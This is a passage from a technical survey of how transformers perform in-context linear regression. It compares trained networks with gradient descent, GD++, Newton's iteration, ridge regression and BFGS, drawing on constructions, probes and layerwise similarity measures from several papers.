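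Erasing the stored state does separate network C from network B. When $z$ is set to zero after the second layer of network C, the third layer takes two gradient steps from scratch and recovers 0.4375 along eigenvalue 0.25. When $M_1$ is set to zero in network B, Newton's update gives $2 \cdot 0 - 0 \cdot S \cdot 0 = 0$, and the prediction is zero in every direction. Network A also recovers 0.4375 after its weights are erased.

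## Gradient descent in linear attention and its second-order variant

The three networks just described are invented, but the case for gradient descent in real transformers also began with weights chosen by hand. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives weights that make a single attention layer perform exactly one gradient step. The construction requires removing the softmax, the function that turns similarity scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The resulting linear self-attention uses the raw scores, and a stack of such layers is called a linear transformer.

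### One layer, one step

Each token holds one example, with the input and the label side by side: $(x_i, y_i)$. The query token holds $(x, 0)$. A layer has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices pick out what two tokens compare, the value matrix picks out what one sends to the other, and the projection matrix scales the result. Starting from zero regression weights, the construction is

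$$W_Q = W_K = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \eta I.$$

The query and key matrices keep only the inputs, so the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_i \cdot x_j$. The value matrix keeps only the label and flips its sign. After the layer has added its update, the inputs are the same as before and the labels have become

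$$y_j \leftarrow y_j - \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_j).$$

The subtracted term is the one-step prediction from the opening section for $x_j$, so each label slot now holds the remaining error on its example. The query's slot started at 0, so it now holds the negative of the prediction, and the readout reverses the sign.

In the earlier two-eigenvalue example, the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), the labels are 1 and 0.5, and $\eta = 1$. The correct prediction for the query (1, 1) is 2. After one layer, the prediction is 1.25 and the label slots hold the remaining errors, 0 and 0.375. A second, identical layer uses these errors to add 0.375 × 0.5 to the prediction, bringing it to 1.4375. Two steps of gradient descent give the same two predictions. The network never stores any regression weights, so it implements the weight-free program from the opening section using attention.

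Whether each layer corresponds to one gradient step depends on the token format. When von Oswald and colleagues put inputs and labels in separate tokens, a trained two-layer network matched only one gradient step. The first layer seemed to copy each label next to its input instead of performing a step.

### What a single trained layer does

Such weights exist, but training may not find them. To check, von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear layer on noiseless problems with 10 dimensions and 10 examples. They compared it with the constructed layer, whose step size they chose by finding what worked best on 10,000 tasks. On new tasks, the two layers' predictions and implied regression weights agreed almost perfectly.

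They acknowledged that two different algorithms could agree this well, so they also compared the weights. Only the products $W_K^\top W_Q$ and $PW_V$ affect the output, and doubling one while halving the other leaves the output unchanged. After they corrected for this one free scale factor, the trained products looked just like the constructed ones. Averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer with the same loss. When the inputs were larger than in training, the trained layer's error grew just as gradient descent's did, because a step size tuned for small inputs overshoots on large ones.

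This is very good evidence, but a single linear layer had little choice. Its prediction is a sum of terms, each of which multiplies the query by two entries from the same example. Reversing the sign of the true weights reverses every label and the right answer. If both signs are equally likely, terms with no label or with a squared label can only add error. All the other terms together have the form

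$$\hat y = x^\top B\, X^\top y,$$

where $B$ is the same for every prompt. That is one gradient step from zero with $B$ as the preconditioner. Training could choose the matrix $B$, but the architecture had already settled the kind of algorithm.

Standard softmax attention is more flexible than linear attention but matches gradient descent less closely. A single softmax head could not match the accuracy of one gradient step. Two heads came much closer, because the exponential of a small score $s$ is about $1 + s$, and subtracting one head from the other cancels the 1, leaving an approximately linear term. The trained heads showed this cancellation but still fell somewhat short of gradient descent.

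### Possible, optimal and learned

Which $B$ is best? Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, answered this for normally distributed inputs and true weights with variance 1 in every direction. They proved that the global minimum of the training loss for one linear layer is one step of preconditioned gradient descent on the average squared error. If the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$ along direction $i$ and the prompt has $n$ examples, the preconditioner multiplies the gradient in that direction by

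$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}.$$

With variances 1 and 0.25, the multipliers approach 1 and 4, the inverses of the variances, as the number of examples grows. With two examples, they are 0.47 and 1. The second term in the denominator acts a bit like a ridge penalty, shrinking the step when there are few examples. If all the variances are equal, the optimum is the plain gradient step of the 2022 construction.

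Training does not necessarily reach a global minimum, but Ahn and colleagues report that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved in 2023 that training a single layer by gradient descent converges to this one. So a single linear layer can implement a gradient step, that step is the best thing it can implement, and training finds it.

With more layers, one of these three claims can be true without the others. Stacking copies of the construction shows that a deep linear transformer can run gradient descent. But Fu and colleagues also have a construction for Newton's iteration, so the existence of a construction does not favor either algorithm.

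The optimality results get weaker with depth. For two layers, Ahn and colleagues found the global minimum only after fixing most of the weights at zero and requiring the remaining matrices to be symmetric. The best such network does gradient descent with a separate step size for each coordinate. For more than two layers, they characterize only certain critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero but which may be saddles rather than minima. Strictly, the theorem shows only that a family of preconditioned methods contains points where the slope is arbitrarily close to zero. Ahn and colleagues also prove that the loss can have several critical points, and leave open what algorithms the others correspond to.

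The experiments are more encouraging. Three-layer networks trained on five-dimensional problems reached near-zero loss, with weights close to the predicted family and clearly different from those for plain gradient descent. However, the same weights were fixed at zero as in the theorems, so training could only find methods of roughly the predicted kind.

Such restrictions can hide the real optimum. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) studied a two-layer linear transformer whose layers share weights, on two-dimensional problems. With fewer than 15 examples, the best weights only rescale the gradient. With 15 or more, they also rotate it, which an analysis that allowed only symmetric matrices would have missed. One possible reason for the rotation is that two identical rotating steps can nearly reproduce two steps of different sizes, which two identical ordinary steps cannot do.

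### GD++

The first sign that deeper networks do something other than plain gradient descent came from the 2022 experiments themselves. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a network that applies one linear layer twice, and it beat two well-tuned gradient steps. Its weights contained the familiar construction plus something extra. Each layer also changed the inputs, including the query:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma S)\,x_j.$$

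They called the combined method GD++.

Changing the inputs changes the data matrix. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, every input shrinks by a factor of $1 - \gamma\lambda$. Since $S$ multiplies inputs by inputs, its eigenvalue shrinks by the square of that factor:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2.$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, an eigenvalue of 1 becomes 0.25, while an eigenvalue of 0.25 becomes 0.191. The condition number falls from 4 to 1.3, so the next gradient step removes more of the error. With the best step size for each dataset, one step leaves 60% of the error in each direction on the original data, but only 13% on the transformed data.

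GD++ fits the earlier description of solvers by their spectral filters. Because the query changes along with the examples, each layer multiplies the missing part of the answer by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue at that layer. After $L$ layers,

$$f(\lambda) = 1 - \prod_{\ell=0}^{L-1}(1 - \eta_\ell \lambda_\ell), \qquad \lambda_{\ell+1} = \lambda_\ell(1-\gamma_\ell\lambda_\ell)^2, \qquad \lambda_0 = \lambda.$$

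Setting every $\gamma_\ell$ to zero gives back plain gradient descent.

The learned values of $\gamma$ fit this account. In networks trained with 25 examples per prompt, $\gamma$ settled at 0.099, and condition numbers in that setting rise sharply once $\gamma$ passes 0.1. For the layer applied twice, GD++ also passed the weight-averaging test. The evidence for deeper networks is weaker. To match a network with five different layers, von Oswald and colleagues had to tune a separate $\eta$ and $\gamma$ for each layer, ten numbers in all. Predictions then agreed almost perfectly, but averaging the weights raised the loss. They suspected that their scale correction was too simple for several layers. This is plausible, but the evidence for the five-layer case is still mostly the agreement in predictions.

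### A gradient method with Newton's rate

Two years later, Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that GD++, with suitable settings, reaches error $\epsilon$ in $O(\log\kappa + \log\log(1/\epsilon))$ steps, where $\kappa$ is the condition number. Typically, only second-order methods such as Newton's converge this fast.

A suitable choice of $\gamma$ shows where the two logarithms come from. At each layer, let $\gamma$ be one third of the inverse of the largest eigenvalue, and then rescale so that the largest eigenvalue is 1 again. The others follow

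$$\lambda \leftarrow \tfrac{9}{4}\,\lambda\left(1-\tfrac{\lambda}{3}\right)^2.$$

A small eigenvalue grows by a factor of almost 9/4 per layer, so the number of layers needed to bring it near 1 is proportional to $\log\kappa$. Once it is near 1, each layer roughly squares the remaining gap, which gives the $\log\log(1/\epsilon)$ term. Successive layers reduce a condition number of 100 to about 45, 20, 9.3, 4.4, 2.3, 1.4, 1.07 and 1.003. One gradient step then removes almost all of the error. On the original data, each step of plain gradient descent would leave 98% of the error in the worst direction, even with the best fixed step size.

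The same GD++ weights can be described as gradient descent or as a second-order method. Each layer takes a gradient step on the inputs it receives, but when the final prediction is compared with the original data, it converges at Newton's rate. The two descriptions differ only in whether they treat the change to the inputs as part of the solver or part of the data, and no measurement of the network can determine which is right. Vladymyrov and colleagues suggest that their theorem explains why Fu and colleagues found trained transformers behaving like Newton's method.

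GD++ and Newton's iteration share a fast convergence rate, so the rate alone cannot show which one a network runs. Their filters differ, however. Three layers of GD++ give a polynomial of degree 13 in $\lambda$, while three Newton iterations from a multiple of the identity give one of degree 8. The two algorithms will therefore disagree on some data, unlike Newton's iteration and the matching gradient descent.

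### When a new name marks a different algorithm

The same update has since appeared under another name in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues, 2025), a study of linear transformers trained to fill in a missing block of a matrix. The matrix has $A$ and $C$ in the top rows and $B$ and $D$ below them, and the network has to recover $D$. In the regression case, each row of $A$ is an example input, $C$ holds the labels, $B$ is the query and $D$ is the answer.

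They then simplified the trained weights. Cutting the attention heads from eight per layer to one made little difference to accuracy. They set small weights to zero, replaced the rest with a few shared values, and ended up with one rule, which they call EAGLE:

$$A \leftarrow A - aAA^\top A, \qquad B \leftarrow B - aBA^\top A,$$
$$C \leftarrow C - bAA^\top C, \qquad D \leftarrow D - bBA^\top C.$$

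The numbers $a$ and $b$ scale inversely with the squared norm of $A$. The rule reproduced the network's activations at every layer, with a mean squared difference of at most about 0.0005. The same weight pattern appeared across ten training runs, so this result is better evidence about what training finds than an existence proof would be.

The first line of the rule transforms the inputs and the query, and the second takes a gradient step on the labels. This is GD++, as Lutz and colleagues acknowledge for the case of a single missing number. They also prove the same kind of fast convergence, but their proof sets $a$ and $b$ to 1/3 and 1, in units of the inverse squared norm, whereas the trained networks settled near 1 and 1.9. The proof therefore shows how fast this kind of update can be, but doesn't strictly cover the networks they trained.

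Why rename it? Lutz and colleagues object that gradient descent adjusts a parameter, and nothing in training told the network that a parameter exists. But they also give a version of EAGLE that does store regression weights and moves them by gradient steps, and it makes the same predictions at every iteration. Their other argument is that, with the constants from the proof and suitable rescaling, the update of $A$ becomes

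$$A \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{2}(3I - AA^\top)A.$$

This is related to the Newton iteration in the earlier sections, but it pushes the nonzero singular values of $A$ toward 1 instead of estimating an inverse. The observation explains very well why the method is fast, but it is equally true of GD++, so EAGLE and GD++ are the same algorithm for ordinary regression.

Even the roles of the blocks are open to interpretation. The standard estimate of the missing block, $BA^{\dagger}C$, is the same if the columns are the examples, with $B$ as the outputs and $C$ as the query. Lutz and colleagues use this second reading when they explain the link to regression. $C$ shrinks from layer to layer because it holds either the remaining errors on the labels (the first reading) or the part of the query that the solver has not yet dealt with (the second), much as in network C of the previous section. Since every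 number is the same either way, even intervening on $C$ can't show which reading is right.

In other settings, the newly named algorithm does differ from GD++. Lutz and colleagues also trained networks in which each attention head receives only the data on one of several simulated machines. Each machine transforms its own inputs, and the machines share and average only their updates to $C$ and $D$. The predictions generally differ from those of GD++ on the pooled data, and the algorithm's speed depends on how much the data on the machines overlap.

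Changing the training tasks can also lead the same architecture to learn a different algorithm. Vladymyrov and colleagues found that linear transformers outperformed GD++ on prompts with varying noise levels. Part of the reason is a term that rescales the labels by an amount that depends on the sum of their squares, which lets the network shrink its predictions when the noise is high. Because of this term, doubling every label doesn't double the network's prediction as it does for GD++, so a test on inputs and outputs can tell the two apart.

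Finding a weight vector hidden in the layers, on the other hand, would not show what the network learned in training. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that every layer of every linear transformer maintains a linear regression model of the examples, even if the network is untrained and its weights are random.

### Networks that divide

All of these updates approach the least-squares answer step by step. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, instead uses the division that layer normalization provides to build a two-layer transformer that outputs the answer directly. The problem is regression with one input feature and an intercept, where the prediction for a query $u$ is

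$$\hat y = \bar y + \frac{s_{xy}}{s_{xx}}(u - \bar x).$$

Here $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the means of the example inputs and labels, $s_{xx}$ is the variance of the inputs, and $s_{xy}$ is their covariance with the labels.

The first layer subtracts the means. The second computes $s_{xx}$ and $s_{xy}$ and writes four numbers at each position: $s_{xx}$, $-s_{xx}$, a tiny multiple of $s_{xy}(x - \bar x)$, and the negative of that. Layer normalization subtracts their average, which is zero, and divides by their standard deviation, which is almost exactly $s_{xx}/\sqrt 2$ because the last two numbers are so small. This turns the third number into a tiny multiple of $(s_{xy}/s_{xx})(x - \bar x)$, which the output weights scale back up. An earlier version, in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, needed many examples because its averages included the query's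 own token, which the newer version masks out.

It is much less clear whether training finds this solution. Hagiwara trained ten networks to predict the least-squares answer, with a penalty that pushed unneeded output weights toward zero. If a network divides the way the construction does, the inverse of its normalization divisor should correlate with $1/s_{xx}$ across prompts. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in two of the ten runs, including the most accurate one. In the earlier paper, it also exceeded 0.9 in two of ten runs, but was only 0.51 in the most accurate network, the exception mentioned in the opening section.

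Even a correlation above 0.9 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test could hardly distinguish division by the variance from division by its square root. With 50 normally distributed inputs of variance 1, the sample variance $s_{xx}$ usually stays fairly close to 1, and over that range the correlation between $1/s_{xx}$ and $1/\sqrt{s_{xx}}$ is above 0.99.

Accuracy is not enough to identify the formula either. The best network in the newer paper had an average squared error of 0.000058, and four steps of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size had 0.000061. Hagiwara argues that two layers are probably too few to perform enough gradient steps. That may be right for such a small network, but it depends on each layer performing about one step, and both GD++ and Newton's iteration make more progress per layer than one gradient step.

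Changing the variance of the inputs would distinguish the closed formula from the four gradient steps. With a step size tuned for inputs of variance 1, four steps leave a fraction $(1 - s_{xx})^4$ of the slope missing. This fraction is about 0.2% at a variance of 1.2 and 100% at a variance of 2. The closed formula gives the right slope in both cases. If a trained network did too, it could not be taking four fixed gradient steps. A wrong slope would be harder to interpret, because a network trained only on variances near 1 may have learned to divide only in that range.

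## Trained transformers matched to ridge regression, gradient descent and Newton's iteration

The weights of a small linear transformer are simple enough to compare directly with those of a hand-built solver. Softmax attention and MLPs make this much harder, so two early studies of full transformers compared predictions instead. The 2022 study found that least squares and ridge regression matched the transformer's predictions most closely, while the 2023 study found that Newton's iteration did.

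### Choosing the nearest solver from a list

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, trained transformers on regression problems with eight input features and 40 examples per prompt. They compared the best network, which had 16 layers, with textbook methods by measuring the average squared difference between their predictions for the same query and the squared distance between their induced weights, the linear rules fitted to each method's predictions.

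The candidate algorithms were two kinds of nearest-neighbor average, one step of gradient descent on all the examples, one pass of gradient descent through the examples one at a time, ridge regression and least squares. On data without noise, least squares was clearly the closest match to the network, with a scaled squared difference below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. The match held even with fewer than eight examples, when many weight vectors fit the data perfectly and least squares picks the shortest.

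Akyürek and colleagues then added noise to the labels and varied both its variance $\sigma^2$ and the variance $\tau^2$ of the true weights. In every case, the ridge penalty that best fitted the network was $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. This penalty minimizes the expected error, so successful training should lead to it whatever algorithm the network uses. Akyürek and colleagues place these results at what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns what a system computes, and treat the algorithm as a separate question.

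Akyürek and colleagues' experiment with depth comes closer to answering that question, because a shallow network may be unable to compute the best answer. They trained separate networks of different depths on data without noise. One-layer networks were nearest to a single gradient step, but still fit it poorly. Networks with two to four layers were nearest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were nearest to least squares. They call these changes "algorithmic phase transitions".

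However, networks that run the same algorithm can have different nearest candidates. Suppose that, in some direction, one gradient step recovers 30% of the least-squares coefficient, ridge regression 85% and least squares 100%. Three networks that recover 40%, 80% and 97% would then get three different labels, even if all of them ran gradient descent for different numbers of steps. The list of candidates did not include Newton's iteration or gradient descent with several steps over all the examples. Since stopping either one early has much the same effect as a ridge penalty, a network that ran a few steps of one of them could easily have been labelled "ridge regression".

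The size of the networks is better evidence about the algorithm. Akyürek and colleagues prove that a transformer can do ridge regression by adding one example at a time to a stored inverse matrix with the Sherman–Morrison formula. In their construction, the number of values stored at each position grows with the square of the number of features. The trained networks came close to ridge regression with activation vectors of length 16 for eight features and length 32 for 16 features. A symmetric matrix for 16 features has 136 distinct entries, so a vector of length 32 is too short to list them all. This is a good reason to doubt that the networks used that construction, but a network could still spread a matrix over many positions.

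None of the listed solvers describes the network exactly. The regression solvers all make predictions that are linear in the query, but when Akyürek and colleagues fitted a linear rule to the network's own predictions, they found that the network was not purely linear when given few examples.

### Probing for the solver's variables

To find out how the network arrives at its answers, Akyürek and colleagues checked whether its activations encode the product $X^\top y$ and the least-squares weights. They froze a network trained on four-feature problems and used probes, small auxiliary models trained to recover a target quantity from the activations of one layer. The probes recovered $X^\top y$ from about layer 7 and the weights from about layer 12. Probes with a hidden layer did better than linear ones, so the network seems to encode both quantities nonlinearly, unlike the hand-built constructions.

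The order is suggestive, since a program would naturally compute $X^\top y$ first. But neither target can distinguish ridge regression, gradient descent and Newton's iteration. All three multiply some function of the data matrix by $X^\top y$, and on noiseless data all end up at or near the least-squares weights. A more useful probe would target something that only one solver computes, such as the weights after three gradient steps or Newton's current estimate of the inverse.

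The probe may also do some of the computation itself. Each probe takes a weighted average of the activations across positions before predicting. If every position stores only its own product $y_i x_i$, the average of these products is proportional to $X^\top y$, so the probe could recover a sum that the network never computed.

As a control, Akyürek and colleagues trained a second network on problems in which every true weight is 1, and then gave it prompts with random weights. Probes did significantly worse on this network, which shows that a probe can't recover the targets from just any transformer that has read the prompt. It is a rather weak control, though, because the second network could solve its training problems without keeping any information about the labels $y$. The right answer was always the sum of the query's coordinates.

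### Matching solver steps to layers

Fu and colleagues published their study in 2023 and revised it in 2024. They took their problems from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). Each problem has 20 features, normally distributed inputs and true weights, and no noise. Their main network had 12 layers with eight attention heads each. They compared the layerwise readouts of this one network with successive steps of each solver, rather than training a separate network for each depth.

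The comparisons use two measures, the cosine similarity of errors and the cosine similarity of induced weights. For the errors, a prompt with 40 examples yields 40 predictions, the first made after one example and the last after all 40. Each comparison matches two lists of 40 errors, and the score is an average over many prompts.

Fu and colleagues define a layer's best-matching step as the solver step with the highest similarity to that layer. Each cell below gives the best-matching number of steps, with the similarity of errors in brackets. The numbers come from heatmaps in the paper's appendix.

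| Layer | Newton's iteration | Conjugate gradient | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 (0.954) | 7 (0.957) | about 50 (0.946) |
| 7 | 14 (0.980) | 12–18 (0.982) | about 250 (0.974) |
| 8 | 16–19 (0.988) | 24–34 (0.990) | 400–1,000 (0.982) |
| 9 | 20 (0.993) | 37 or more (0.994) | 900 or more (0.986) |

All three solvers fit well at each of these layers. Conjugate gradient, a method that uses only gradients but follows better search directions than gradient descent, fits slightly better than Newton's iteration at all four layers and at least as well at every other layer from the third onward. On induced weights, plain gradient descent slightly beats Newton's iteration from layer 6 to layer 12, where the scores are 0.978 and 0.974. These gaps are all too small to justify choosing one algorithm over another. If the researcher can pick the number of steps freely, several solvers will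 fit any given layer.

### What a similarity of 0.98 means

A high score for similarity of errors is also easier to get than it looks. After $t < 20$ examples, the prompt contains no information about $20 - t$ of the 20 dimensions of the true weights. The solvers in the table all leave those components at zero, so they make the same error there, with an expected square of $20 - t$. These expected squares add up to 190 over the positions with 1 to 19 examples, and a fully converged solver makes no other errors.

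Now compare this solver with a method that always predicts zero. Its expected squared error is 20 at each of the 40 positions, or 800 in total, and this includes the 190 that the two methods share. The similarity of their errors is therefore about

$$\frac{190}{\sqrt{190 \times 800}} \approx 0.49.$$

The measurements agree with this estimate. The transformer's first layer scores 0.51 against 20 Newton iterations, although its induced weights have almost no similarity to the solvers'. So even a method that has learned nothing scores about 0.5.

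The measure can still distinguish very different methods. Fu and colleagues also trained an LSTM on the same task. Its errors had a similarity of 0.954 with online gradient descent, which processes one example at a time, and 0.920 with Newton's iteration. The transformer's similarities were 0.806 and 0.991, respectively. This is convincing evidence that the transformer uses the whole set of examples in a way that the LSTM does not. Solvers that work on all the examples at once are much harder to distinguish from one another.

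### The rate across layers

The better evidence is how the best-matching step changes from layer to layer. For Newton's iteration, the best matches at layers 3 to 9 are 2, 5, 8, 10, 14, about 17 and 20 iterations, a nearly linear increase of about three per layer. After layer 9 the increase levels off because both the network and the solver have nearly reached the least-squares answer. For gradient descent, the number of matching steps grows exponentially with depth, and some layers make as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

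Fu and colleagues cite both the straight line for Newton's iteration and the exponential curve for gradient descent as evidence that the transformer converges at Newton's rate. But the two results are largely one finding, because $k$ Newton iterations equal $2^k$ steps of a suitably preconditioned gradient descent. Fu and colleagues found the same exponential curve when they compared Newton's iteration directly with gradient descent, with no transformer involved.

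(Twenty Newton iterations match only about 1,000 plain gradient steps in the table, and not $2^{20}$, or about a million, because of the starting point. Fu and colleagues start Newton's iteration from a multiple of $S$, so the million equivalent steps are preconditioned by $S$, which slows down the weak directions. If an eigenvalue is a thousandth of the largest one, a million such steps achieve about as much as a thousand plain ones.)

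The straight line does not single out Newton's iteration either, because a whole family of related methods would produce one, with different slopes. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes this family, in which one iteration of order $n$ raises the missing part of the answer to the $n$th power. Newton's iteration has order 2, so three iterations raise the missing part to the eighth power. One iteration of order 8 from the same start gives exactly the same weights. With order 3, the transformer's progress would come to about 1.9 iterations per layer, because $3^{1.9}$ is about 8.

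Giannou and colleagues trained linear-attention networks with one to six layers on ten-feature problems. Each network's predictions lay between those of second-order (Newton) and third-order methods run for as many iterations as the network had layers. The researchers explain this by counting powers of the data matrix. One linear-attention layer multiplies together three quantities from its input, so two layers can reach the ninth power. Two Newton iterations reach the seventh power, and two third-order iterations reach the seventeenth.

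The number of Newton iterations matched per layer also depends on the architecture. When Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer network with one attention head per layer instead of eight, the best match rose from about 9 Newton iterations at layer 7 to about 20 at layer 12, or roughly two per layer. The figure of three iterations per layer therefore measures one network's speed and probably does not reflect three separate operations inside each layer.

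The paper's title became more cautious. Giannou and colleagues cite the 2023 version as *Transformers learn higher-order optimization methods for in-context learning*, but the revised title refers only to "second-order convergence rates". The evidence mainly concerns speed, so it supports the revised title much better.

### A transformer that does run Newton's iteration

In the main step of Fu and colleagues' construction for Newton's iteration, the network works with a large matrix without storing it in one place.

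Each position $j$ stores its own input $x_j$ and the product $M x_j$, where $M$ is the current estimate of the inverse. In the attention step, position $t$ computes a score $(Mx_j) \cdot x_t$ for every example and uses it to weight the vector $Mx_j$. The sum over all examples is $MSMx_t$. Subtracting half of this from the stored product gives

$$\left(M - \tfrac{1}{2}MSM\right)x_t.$$

The MLP then doubles the result to $(2M - MSM)\,x_t$, the next Newton iterate applied to $x_t$. The network represents $M$ only through its product with each input, so the number of values per position grows linearly with the number of features, not quadratically. Consistent with this, Fu and colleagues found that single-head networks with activation vectors of length 32 or 64 could match least squares on 20-feature problems, while smaller ones failed.

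(The proof replaces softmax with ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, and uses two heads with scores of opposite sign. As printed, it adds the two heads' outputs, which would turn each score into its absolute value. Giving the second head the opposite output sign fixes this.)

The trained network can't be using this construction as written, because the construction would need 29 layers to perform 21 iterations and the network has 12. The Newton layers in the proof also let every position attend to all the examples, while each position in the trained network can attend only to earlier ones. Fu and colleagues sketch an extension to this restricted attention when there are many more examples than features, but leave the full proof open. They also point out that different weights would make the same design compute other sums of powers of $S$. The construction therefore shows that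 a transformer can run Newton's iteration, but also that it can run many related algorithms.

### The case against first-order methods

Gradient descent is a first-order method, which means it uses the slope of the error surface but not its curvature. Fu and colleagues argue that the transformer must use both, and their best experiment uses ill-conditioned data, where curvature matters most.

In one experiment, the inputs had a variance of 100 in ten directions and 1 in the other ten, giving the covariance a condition number of 100. The directions were chosen at random for each prompt. The transformer still performed well, and its last layers matched about 21 Newton iterations, as before. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, so a 12-layer network using it would have to perform more than 160 steps per layer.

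The similarity scores alone would not have shown this, because the best scores at layer 12 were 0.988 for Newton's iteration and 0.986 for gradient descent, whose score was still rising at 3,000 steps. The important difference is the number of steps. Even the original experiment contained some badly conditioned prompts, because 20 random examples in 20 dimensions typically give a data matrix with a condition number in the thousands. This helps explain why gradient descent needed so many steps there too.

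A fixed preconditioner could not make gradient descent match the transformer in this experiment, because the weak directions in the data are random and a matrix that rescales them correctly for one prompt will rescale the wrong directions for the next. The network would have to compute a new preconditioner for each prompt. The ideal one is the inverse of the data matrix, and Fu and colleagues note that computing it seems to be as hard as the regression problem itself. Even on well-conditioned data, preconditioned gradient descent reduces the error by a roughly constant factor per step, whereas the transformer's error fell faster and faster between layers 3 and 8.

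A cleverer way of using gradients would not be enough either, if each layer evaluates only one gradient. Fu and colleagues cite a 1983 result by Nemirovski and Yudin that gradient-based methods need at least on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps to reach error $\epsilon$ on smooth, strongly convex problems, and a similar 2016 bound by Arjevani and colleagues for quadratic problems such as regression. Newton's iteration converges faster than either bound allows for gradient-based methods. For ill-conditioned problems, they also cite a conjecture by Sharan and colleagues that the number of steps any first-order method needs grows as a power of the condition number.

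After 12 gradient evaluations, the fraction of the error that remains along each eigenvector is a polynomial of degree 12 in the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues can lie anywhere between 1 and 100, the best such polynomial is a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial, which still leaves about 18% of the error in the worst direction. Gradient descent with the best fixed step size leaves 79%. Twelve layers with one gradient evaluation each therefore can't guarantee an accurate answer, even with the best step sizes.

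This is a strong argument against each layer taking a small, fixed number of ordinary gradient steps, but much weaker evidence about what the layers do instead. The lower bounds count gradient evaluations on fixed data, so they don't apply to GD++, which transforms the data at every layer. Fu and colleagues accept this and count GD++ as support for their claim, so their term "second-order" describes a convergence speed that several quite different procedures share.

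### The match to BFGS

Fu and colleagues found that the other second-order method, BFGS, also fit. BFGS starts with a rough estimate of the inverse curvature and improves it after each step, using the change in the gradient. From layer 6 to layer 11, the transformer's progress had a linear relationship with that of BFGS, as it had with that of Newton's iteration. On the ill-conditioned data, the relationship was linear from layer 4 to layer 11.

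Fu and colleagues contrast BFGS with conjugate gradient and limited-memory BFGS, both of which converged more slowly than the transformer. Between layers 3 and 8, the number of conjugate gradient steps that best matches each layer roughly doubles from one layer to the next. Neither method uses full second-order information, so Fu and colleagues treat the slower convergence as further evidence that the transformer does.

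This contrast is less informative than it seems, because BFGS and conjugate gradient can be the same method. Peng, Canessa and colleagues (2021) explain in *Quasi-Newton methods for minimizing a quadratic function subject to uncertainty* that the two compute identical weights at every step on a strictly convex quadratic problem if BFGS starts from the identity matrix, each step goes exactly to the lowest point along its direction, and there is no rounding error. *The conjugate gradient method with various viewpoints* (2019) suggests that Nazareth may have been the first to notice this. Least squares is a strictly convex quadratic problem when there are at least as many independent examples as features. With fewer examples, the same argument works within the space that the examples span.

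If the two methods are the same in theory, the difference in how closely they match the transformer must come from how they were run. Fu and colleagues give an exact step-size rule for conjugate gradient but do not specify one for BFGS. Rounding is another likely cause. Without it, both methods would finish in at most 20 steps on these problems, yet the similarity to conjugate gradient keeps changing well past step 20. Peng and colleagues expect BFGS, but not conjugate gradient, to keep choosing good directions in finite-precision arithmetic. The transformer's closer match to BFGS may therefore partly reflect the methods' different sensitivity to rounding.

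*Non-asymptotic Global Convergence Rates of BFGS with Exact Line Search* (2024) recounts a classical result that a class of methods, including BFGS and the older DFP, produces identical steps when the methods use exact line search and the same starting points. In that setting, a researcher could not tell which of these methods a network runs, even from a perfect match at every layer.

Conjugate gradient uses only gradients and finishes within 20 steps, so the lower bound of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps can't apply at every level of accuracy in 20 dimensions. In principle, a 12-layer network that performed two conjugate gradient steps per layer could finish. The measurements count against this, since the number of matching steps doubled at each layer instead of growing by two.

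### What a retrained readout can add

All of Fu and colleagues' layerwise results depend on readouts that they trained after training the network. A linear readout can't solve a regression problem from the raw prompt, because it applies the same weights to every prompt and can't multiply inputs by labels. But it can combine partial results that the network itself has not combined.

Suppose that a layer has computed only two numbers for each query,

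$$p_1 = x^\top X^\top y \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_2 = x^\top S X^\top y,$$

and that every data matrix has the eigenvalues 1 and 0.25, as in the earlier example. A readout trained to predict the outputs would find the combination $5p_1 - 4p_2$. Its spectral filter is $\lambda(5 - 4\lambda)$, which equals 1 at both eigenvalues, so the readout gives the exact least-squares answer. Two gradient steps of size 1 use the same two numbers, in the combination $2p_1 - p_2$, and recover only 44% of the coefficient in the weaker direction. The readout would make this layer look as if it had finished the problem, when the network itself had computed two ingredients and no estimate at all.

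Real prompts have varying eigenvalues, so no fixed combination would be perfect, but training would still find the one that works best on average for each layer. Part of the improvement from layer to layer could then come from the readouts. This would affect the comparison of rates, the study's best evidence, because the solvers have no trained readouts.

Fu and colleagues report that the predictions improve progressively only if they retrain the readout at every layer. In the linear transformers of the previous section, the query's label slot holds the running prediction at every layer, up to a sign, so one readout would work for every layer. If the trained transformer needs a different readout at each layer, it probably does not keep its current estimate in one fixed place. It may move the estimate around, or it may not form one until late in the computation.

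Training a separate network for each depth, as Akyürek and colleagues and Giannou and colleagues did, avoids this problem because each prediction is a network's final output. But a network trained with three layers has to finish in three, and may use a different method from the first three layers of a deeper network. A researcher could instead keep one network and overwrite what one layer passes to the next, which would show whether the later layers use the estimate that the readout finds.

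## Adversarial and out-of-distribution tests of the candidate solvers

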